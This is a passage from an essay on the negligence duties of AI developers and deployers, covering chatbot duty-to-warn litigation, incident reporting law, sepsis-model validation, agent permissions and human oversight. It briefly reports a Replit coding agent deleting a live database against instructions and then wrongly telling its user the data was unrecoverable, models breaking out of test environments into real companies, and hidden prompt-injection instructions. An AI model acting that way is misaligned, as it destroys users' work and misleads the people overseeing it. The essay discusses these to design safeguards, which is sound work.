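American law doesn't normally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

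The same court limited the rule in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one, and he killed a child within a day of his release. The court found no duty to warn, partly because the threat didn't identify a victim and a general warning to parents would have achieved little.

The Tumbler Ridge cases may show how far this reasoning extends to chatbots. On 10 February 2026 the shooter killed eight people and injured dozens more before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her first account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, and its staff had discussed at the time whether to tell the police. British Columbia's government sued in September, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to do so, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins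 In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province says that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that he is "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

An apology doesn't establish a legal duty, and OpenAI has asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the victims' claims. It filed the request weeks before an unredacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's special duty to warn, and says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. When the answers became more cautious, she complained, said that she would use another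 company's AI, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. The judge ruled on 3 December that most of the chat material in the court papers should be public, but hasn't decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

Some of these facts also help the plaintiffs. Software that refuses one person's prompts 1,800 times can count the refusals, and a total that high is an obvious reason for a human to review the account. The shooter's move to another AI suggests that banning or frustrating a violent user may just send them to a competitor, whereas a call to the police deals with the person whichever AI they use.

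There is a reasonable case for extending the *Tarasoff* duty to chatbot developers. People confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and the developer may be the only one who knows about a threat. Its reviewers have already read the conversation, so warning someone would take little extra effort.

One argument against reporting users to the police is that most reports could be about innocent people. Suppose one user in a million is planning a mass shooting. A detector that is 99% sensitive and 99% specific would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every real planner, and reviewers who were right 95% of the time would still wrongly confirm about 500 of them. A therapist sees a few dozen patients and can question them in person, while a developer's reviewer has only text, often from a stranger in another country whose police the reviewer has never dealt with. Users who fear a police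 visit may also stop mentioning violent or suicidal thoughts, and then nobody can direct them to help.

These objections defeat a duty to find every dangerous user, but they are weaker against a duty to act once a trained reviewer has concluded that a threat is serious and credible. The estimate of danger then rests on what the person wrote as well as on the detector's average accuracy. At that stage, courts could reasonably require the developer to protect an identifiable person or place, usually by calling the police. In Tumbler Ridge, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI's staff had reached such a conclusion and that a police report in June would have prevented the shooting the following February. The second point may be hard to prove, since in *Tarasoff* the police were warned and the killing still happened.

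Sometimes another precaution matters more than a warning. Doe already knew that her former boyfriend was dangerous, and she needed OpenAI to close his account.

### Reporting serious incidents

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers of these systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without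 undue delay.

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They are injuries resulting from theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, from a single incident. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would not normally qualify as a critical safety incident.

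The public has so far learned very little from these laws. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Most of what outsiders know about the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 comes from the testers' own accounts. Those accounts were useful. OpenAI's July disclosure gave other testers a reason to examine their own set-ups, and Anthropic searched its records and found runs that nobody had noticed at the time. But the companies chose what to include in their accounts, and the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information.

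Candour can also hurt a company. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in against it. A company that stays quiet avoids this unless someone else discovers the problem. Mandatory reporting reduces the advantage of staying quiet by penalising concealment. It would work better if it covered near misses and harm to individuals as well as catastrophes, since many similar small incidents can reveal a fault before a large one does.

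### Privacy and the consequences of knowing

To detect suicidal users, a developer also has to examine the conversations of people who are not suicidal. In the worked example, reviewers would read 9,985 harmless but probably intimate conversations each week for every million users. Some would be about illnesses, affairs or abuse. A leak of those records could do serious harm, so the loss of privacy counts towards the burden of monitoring under the Hand formula.

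The developer can avoid much of that loss. Software can do the first sorting without showing anything to an employee. Reviewers can see the relevant part of a conversation without the user's name, and learn the name only if they decide to contact someone. The developer can delete unflagged conversations sooner than flagged ones and record who opened each file. It should also tell users plainly what it scans for and when it might call the police, so that they don't mistake the chatbot for a confidential adviser.

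Privacy law may also restrict disclosure, though less than companies sometimes suggest. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law on the privacy of electronic messages, as a reason to keep the shooter's chats sealed. The judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown the Act applied to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny.

Monitoring also increases the care that a developer owes, because the developer then knows more about the risk. In the example, a user picked at random has a 0.15% chance of showing signs of suicidal planning. The chance is 13% for a flagged user and about 74% for one whose flag a reviewer has confirmed. The expected harm that a precaution could prevent rises in proportion, so the developer may owe a confirmed user a phone call, even though calling every user would be absurd. If the developer has also told parents that it will alert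 them to signs of distress, they may watch their child less closely, and a court can hold the developer to the care it offered.

Choosing not to look for danger signs is a poor legal strategy for the developer of a large consumer chatbot, though its lawyers might conclude, as with testing, that it is safer. OpenAI has published an estimate of how common the signs are, and California requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for suicidal users, so a developer that switched off its detector could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect them. The same strategy may be right for a small company whose product helps people write invoices, because reading every customer's invoices would be intrusive and would prevent almost no harm.

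## Deployers: choosing, testing and configuring a system

A developer can see how an AI tool performs across many hospitals, but each hospital has to decide whether to use it, because the hospital knows what its staff do now and what happens to patients when staff make mistakes. A careful deployer decides whether AI suits the task, questions the supplier, tests the system on its own data and sets permissions and limits. It decides what would stop the rollout before it runs a pilot, and it tests the system again after each update.

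### Whether to use AI, and what to ask the supplier

Mandagere reports that the UKJT drafters think a court will often need to examine whether using AI at all was reasonable. The deployer therefore has to compare the tool with whatever it would replace. A tool that misses 8% of tumours may help a hospital whose radiologists miss 12%, but may add little if they miss 4%. Many organisations have never measured their own error rate, so they often need to do that first. If the tool is much better and affordable, refusing to use it could itself be negligent.

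It also matters whether anyone would notice a mistake. A shop that uses AI to write product descriptions can see the errors on its website, but a lender that rejects good applicants never finds out that they would have repaid.

Failing to investigate a system before using it professionally is likely to be a breach of duty, according to A&O Shearman, particularly if the system is new or its provider untested. The supplier's documents should answer some of the deployer's questions. These are easy to forget:

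- What counted as a correct answer in your tests, and who decided?
- Which alarm threshold produced the accuracy you advertise?
- Can we switch off each feature separately?
- Who receives the system's alerts, and what happens when that person leaves?
- Will you tell us before an update, and can we keep the old version while we test the new one?

Some deployers can't question the developer of their system because they don't know who it is. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16.8% of hospitals in 2024 were unsure who had developed their predictive models, up from 1% a year earlier.

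### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a tool that did worse in a hospital than in its maker's tests is a model for predicting sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals. The model gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the scores from Epic's model with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured the model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Random scores would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers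 found 0.63.

The researchers also tested the Epic Sepsis Model at an alarm threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and only 12% of its alarms were right. Even the correct alarms were often of little use. Only 183 concerned patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, so in most of the others the doctors had already acted.

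The problem was how Epic defined sepsis and its onset, not its arithmetic. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. A model built that way learns to predict what doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria and removed scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. A hospital could have spotted the problem before installing the tool by asking Epic what counted as a correct answer.

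### Why results differ between hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each customer can tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It outperformed the old version at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Its performance still varied considerably between the systems, even though all four had tuned it first.

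The model did better at hospitals where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at two large specialist centres, where cases were more complicated.

The model can't reliably predict sepsis in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour and before a blood count was available, compared with about 10% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The researchers excluded these patients, so the published accuracy doesn't cover them.

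**Workflow.** An alarm is useful only if it comes before staff would have acted anyway. At Michigan, the typical alarm came about seven hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, but at Emory it came only 1.4 hours before.

To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alarm threshold at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases at Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's.

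The study didn't measure whether the model saved lives. It also began after the hospitals had switched the model on, so alarms may have prompted some of the tests and treatment that the researchers used to identify sepsis. It still makes a strong case for local validation, because the differences appeared within a single product. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

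### How many hospitals test their tools

Huang and colleagues found that 62.6% of American hospitals using predictive models had checked most or all of them for accuracy in 2023, and 70.7% had in 2024. The share that had done so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored their models after installing them. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that hospitals were asked specifically about evaluation on their own data.

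These are hospitals' own accounts, and a hospital that compared only twenty scans with the tool's answers could truthfully say it had checked accuracy. The accounts still matter legally, because once most hospitals test their tools, one that doesn't will find it hard to argue that testing is impractical.

Testing may be falling behind again as hospitals adopt newer tools. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the previous year's share. The most common use was writing up consultations from recordings. To test these notes, a hospital has to have someone compare a sample with the recordings, because counting alarms won't work.

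A good local test includes enough of the cases the system is meant to detect. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis. If the hospital tries a tool on 1,000 patients, only about 20 will have sepsis. If the tool catches 14 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Testing it on 10,000 past patients would narrow the range to about 63% to 76%, if it caught the same share of cases. The hospital can then run the tool on current patients, with the scores hidden from staff, to check that live data reach it properly.

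### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a year, 200 of whom develop sepsis, and its local test gives these results. A false alarm costs $100 in staff time and blood tests. An alarm for a real case prevents $4,000 of harm on average. This figure is modest because doctors would have noticed many of the cases without the alarm.

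| Alarm at a score of | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Cost of misses and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 196 | $419,600 |
| 20 | 140 | 60 | 980 | $338,000 |
| 10 | 180 | 20 | 2,940 | $374,000 |

The hospital should choose a threshold of 20. Lowering it from 40 to 20 adds about 20 false alarms for each extra case caught, and lowering it from 20 to 10 adds 49. Catching a case is worth 40 false alarms here, so only the first change is justified.

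Another hospital could reasonably choose a threshold of 10. If it had few doctors on duty at night and each useful alarm prevented $6,000 of harm, a caught case would be worth 60 false alarms. The supplier can't make this choice for either hospital. The figures assume that staff respond to every alarm. People who get 3,000 false alarms a year may start to ignore them, which is a reason to prefer the higher threshold when the totals are close.

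### Permissions and limits for agents

A false sepsis alarm has no effect until a nurse responds, but an AI agent can send an email or delete a file itself. The deployer therefore has to decide what the agent can do, as well as how accurate it needs to be.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

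Lemkin's instruction depended on the agent's obedience. Four kinds of limit don't.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that books dental appointments needs the calendar and patients' phone numbers, but not their X-rays or the practice's bank account. It should have its own login, so that the practice can see what it did and cancel its access. Combinations of permissions also matter. Attackers can hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and even well-defended models sometimes follow them. An agent that opens strangers' emails therefore shouldn't also be able to send patients' records outside the practice.

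**Spending and action limits** cap the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. Suppose an online shop's agent approves refunds, and once every five years a fault makes it approve every request over a weekend, at a cost of $150,000. A limit of $5,000 a day would reduce the loss to $10,000, saving an average of $28,000 a year. If approving refunds above the limit takes $2,000 of staff time a year, the Hand formula clearly requires the limit.

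**Reversible actions** give people time to correct a mistake. An agent can save an email as a draft, move a file to a recycling folder for 30 days or hold a payment overnight. A person should approve any action that can't be undone before the agent takes it.

**A separate test environment** holds copied or invented data and has no route to the live system. The deployer should check for itself that the two are separate, because in several of the 2026 tests in which models broke into real companies, the developers had believed that their environments were closed.

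These limits make an agent less useful, since one that must ask about everything saves little time. A deployer can start with tight limits and relax them as it learns which actions the agent handles well.

### Piloting, stopping and retesting

A pilot shows how people use the system, which testing on past records can't do. A hospital, for example, might start with one ward and keep the old procedure running alongside the new one.

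A hospital piloting an AI alert tool should decide beforehand what would stop the rollout, because stopping will be harder once it has spent money and trained staff. Suppose the tool caught 70% of cases in the local test, and the hospital will stop if it catches fewer than 60 of the first 100. A tool that still catches 70% would be stopped only about 1% of the time, while one that had dropped to 50% would be stopped 97% of the time. At 200 cases a year, 100 cases take six months, so the hospital also needs quicker triggers, such as a day without any alarms or a death after a missed case. It should also name a person with the authority to switch the tool off.

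Pilots can also go on too long. The lawyer Amanda Leiu writes that 90% of the AI tools on trial in the NHS are stuck in pilots, because each trust relies on its own temporary IT. When one trust finds that a tool works, others still have to test it from scratch. The government is putting nearly £6m into a shared platform for trials. That should spare hospitals from repeating the same work, though each would still need to check its own threshold.

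An update can make a deployer's earlier tests and settings unreliable. A hospital that moved to the second Epic model and kept its old threshold of 6 would have had far more alarms than it needed, because thresholds of 14 to 37 were enough to catch 60% of cases at the four health systems. The simplest precaution is to keep a few hundred past cases with known answers and run them through each new version before staff use it. The deployer should do the same when it changes something itself, such as its scanners or the instructions it gives a chatbot.

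### What a small firm can reasonably do

A hospital or bank can employ people to choose, test and configure an AI system. American bank regulators told banks in 2011 to have their models checked by people who neither built nor used them. A ten-person company has no such staff, but it can do a smaller version of each step.

| Step | Hospital or bank | Ten-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Committee compares the tool with current error rates | Owner avoids uses where a mistake could seriously hurt someone |
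| Supplier | Detailed questions and a technical review | Established product, its stated limits and a call to another customer |
| Local test | Hundreds or thousands of past cases, broken down by group | Fifty past cases with known answers |
| Permissions | Separate logins, managed by security staff | Drafts only, with a low spending limit |
| Pilot | One department, with a written stopping rule | Two weeks in which the owner reads every output |
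| Updates | Rerun the full test set | Rerun the same fifty cases |

If a system passes fifty tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. That may be good enough for drafting replies to customers, which someone will read before sending, but it is nowhere near good enough for diagnosing patients. If a small firm lacks the resources for thorough testing, it is better to choose safer tasks than to test dangerous ones less.

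Small deployers can also share the cost of validation. In the fifty-hospital example, local validation cost each hospital $30,000 and prevented $60,000 of harm. At a clinic that used the tool a tenth as often, the same test would prevent only $6,000 of harm, so reasonable care wouldn't require the clinic to pay for it by itself. If ten such clinics shared one test, each would pay $3,000, and reasonable care would require it. This works only if the clinics have similar patients and scanners.

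### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A deployer can fail to take reasonable care even when the stakes are small, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on the airline's website after a grandmother's death in November 2022. Its answer was that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the week, and Air Canada refused.

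Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the company's website. It held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". Another page on the website had the correct information, but this was no defence because customers had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

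The ruling has limited value as precedent. It came from a tribunal rather than a court, as Business Law Today points out. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions, with Moffatt representing himself and an employee representing the airline. Air Canada gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the chatbot may not have used AI.

The tribunal never identified the precaution Air Canada should have taken. It seems to have inferred carelessness from the chatbot's wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, the claimant lost partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done. A deployer that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore do better than Air Canada.

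The result was probably still right. An airline has a limited number of fare policies, and an employee could ask the chatbot a few questions about each in an afternoon.

### Duties that a deployer can't hand over

Some deployers may be liable even if they choose and test a tool carefully. The UKJT drafters think an NHS Trust's non-delegable duty to its patients can make it liable for a supplier's faulty diagnostic tool. They added this point only in the final version of their Legal Statement, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). Mandagere explains that diagnosis is an integral part of the care the Trust has taken responsibility for providing.

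A non-delegable duty is a duty to see that care is taken, whoever does the work. The patient would therefore probably still have to show that someone was careless, but that could be the developer rather than the Trust. Employers owe a similar duty to give their staff a safe system of work, which could matter when AI directs machinery in a warehouse.

The doctrine doesn't cover all outsourced care. In *JMH v Akramy* (2020), the High Court held that an NHS body owed no such duty to a patient of an outsourced primary care service (Deka Chambers, *Outsourcing of NHS services*, 2020). The patient had sued that body because one of the other defendants had only £3m of insurance and another had none. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system could face the same problem if the supplier is a start-up that can't pay for a serious injury.

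Careful selection is still worthwhile for the Trust. It prevents injuries, and when the Trust has to pay for one, it should be able to claim a larger contribution from the developer if it chose and tested the tool well than if it ignored obvious faults.

### The suit over Google's AI in a school

A recent American suit shows how much a deployer's precautions can depend on its supplier. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old North Carolina girl sued Google in California. They say she spent months discussing suicide with its Gemini model on a school laptop. She survived. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved to federal court. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the school isn't a defendant.

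According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), the school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app but not Google's search engine, which contains AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature. On 17 March, monitoring software flagged a student's document titled "Funeral". Her mother logged into the school account from elsewhere and saw her daughter writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened.

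If these allegations are true, Google could have taken the most effective precautions. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports the complaint's allegations that schools couldn't turn off AI in search and that Google's products never issued an alert. A separate switch for AI would have let every school turn it off and keep ordinary search. Google replies that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards.

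The school could have logged in as a student and tried to reach a chatbot, which takes minutes and might have revealed AI Mode. If the feature really couldn't be turned off, the school could only have blocked the whole search engine, which would have made everyone's schoolwork much harder, or warned parents, which would have taken almost no effort. It could also have checked its alerts. The family's lawyers say in the EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that the warning reached her parents through a counsellor who had left nine months earlier and was still receiving alerts because someone had misconfigured the software. Sending a test alert each term would have exposed the mistake.

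**Her parents** could do much less. They say that they didn't know she had access to Gemini and that Google withholds records of students' AI conversations from parents and schools. They could have asked the school what the laptop allowed, but a parent who knew the school had blocked chatbots would have had little reason to ask.

Google changed its settings for schools the same week. Love (2026), in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, reports that Google turned off AI tools, including Search, by default, but that schools that turn Search back on must accept its AI features. BNN Bloomberg, however, reports that the AI in Search wasn't among the tools Google was disabling. On either account, schools still can't choose Search without AI. Schools now know about the feature, so a school that leaves it on will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

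## Deployers: human oversight

Testing and tight permissions reduce a system's mistakes but don't eliminate them, so most deployers also need people to catch the remaining ones. Human oversight means that someone monitors an AI system and steps in when it is likely to cause harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) considers oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A reviewer who approves everything therefore provides no effective oversight, and one who often overrules a good system can make matters worse.

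### Forms of oversight and what they need

The strictest form of human oversight is to require a person's approval before each action. It suits decisions that are infrequent and hard to undo, such as dismissing an employee. The second form is supervision, in which the system acts on its own while someone watches and can stop it. This works for a slow warehouse robot, but not for an agent that can send a thousand emails before anyone intervenes. The third form is to review decisions after they have been carried out. This comes too late for the first person harmed, but it can reveal patterns that no single case would, such as a CV-ranking tool that keeps rejecting older applicants.

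A deployer can combine these forms. In examples from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an individual report, a system designer looks for declining accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer can order that the system be retrained.

Human overseers need information, competence, time, authority and a willingness to disagree. A radiologist who checks a scan-reading tool has to see the scan itself, be able to recognise a tumour unaided, have a few minutes to look, and be free to overrule the tool without asking a manager. Overseers can easily lose the willingness to disagree. If accepting the tool's answer takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, a busy radiologist has a reason to accept.

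### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the work of oversight between the developer and the deployer. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

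- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

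According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer of a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at work.

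Neither article mentions time, though "necessary support" could reasonably include it. The omission matters because a developer can warn about automation bias on the screen, but only the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

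### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. On tasks where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

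Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found much the same pattern. People with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

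Giving a person an AI tool therefore usually helps, but adding a person to an AI system that is already better at the task than the person may not. These averages cover very different tasks, though, and mostly measure typical performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

AI support has been a clear success in breast cancer screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. AI support helped less with open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

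Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how easily people can check the output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits both results. A deployer can apply it by asking how long a competent person would need to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

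### Automation bias

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Real tools make far fewer errors, and no patient depended on these readings, so the effect in a hospital may be smaller.

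A missing alert can mislead people too. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they typically found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors.

Training doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, while the other group scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage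 points. Because all the physicians had taken the training, the trial shows that it wasn't enough to prevent the problem, but not whether it helped.

Choosing sceptical reviewers may not be enough either. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, regardless of their attitude to AI.

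Changing what reviewers see looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial can't show which cue helped, but such a display would cost little next to a reviewer's salary, so a deployer could reasonably try it.

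### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. When working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after.

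The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 32% of procedures before using AI, 40% while using it and 36% afterwards. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 27% and 28%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

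The two studies used different measures, and the Polish centres were still using AI routinely when doctors did the unaided procedures. The Norwegian results would be surprising if skills usually fell as far as they appeared to in the Polish study, but they don't rule out a smaller decline. Without waiting for researchers to settle the question, a hospital can have staff do some cases without AI each month and compare their results over time. This also keeps staff in practice in case the system fails.

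### A staffing example

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 2,000 claims a day and wants a person to approve every decision. A proper check takes three minutes, so the office needs 100 hours of review a day. Its four reviewers can each review for six hours a day, which leaves 43 seconds per claim.

The system decides 2,000 claims a day and gets 2% of them, or 40, wrong. When managers plant known errors among the claims, the reviewers catch 30% of them. If they do equally well with real errors, they catch 12 of the 40 and miss 28. If they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 1,960 correct decisions, they add about 20 errors. The office then makes about 48 wrong decisions a day, compared with 40 if it had no reviewers.

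The table compares this with two alternatives, on the assumption that reviewers with three minutes catch 70% of errors and still overturn 1% of correct decisions, and that the 480 claims the system is least certain about contain 80% of its errors.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Errors missed | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
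| Every claim, 43 seconds each | 4 | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Every claim, three minutes each | 17 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| The 480 least certain claims, three minutes each | 4 | 18 | 4 | 22 |

Having the original four reviewers concentrate on the uncertain claims would help more than hiring 13 more reviewers, and would cost almost nothing. The four would miss more of the system's errors than a team of 17, but they would review far fewer correct decisions and so have fewer chances to overturn one by mistake. This benefit depends on the system's errors being concentrated among the claims it is uncertain about. If those 480 claims contained no more errors than a random selection, the office would still make about 38 wrong decisions a day. During local validation, the office should measure how concentrated the errors are before relying on this approach.

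### Designing the reviewer's job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked but critical part of oversight. Many changes to work design cost little compared with hiring more people.

An office that reviews uncertain cases should also check a random sample of the rest, in case the system is confidently wrong. If it used 40 of its 480 daily checks this way, reviewers would find about one error a week among the claims the system had rated as safe. A sudden rise in that number would suggest that the system's confidence was no longer a reliable guide to its accuracy.

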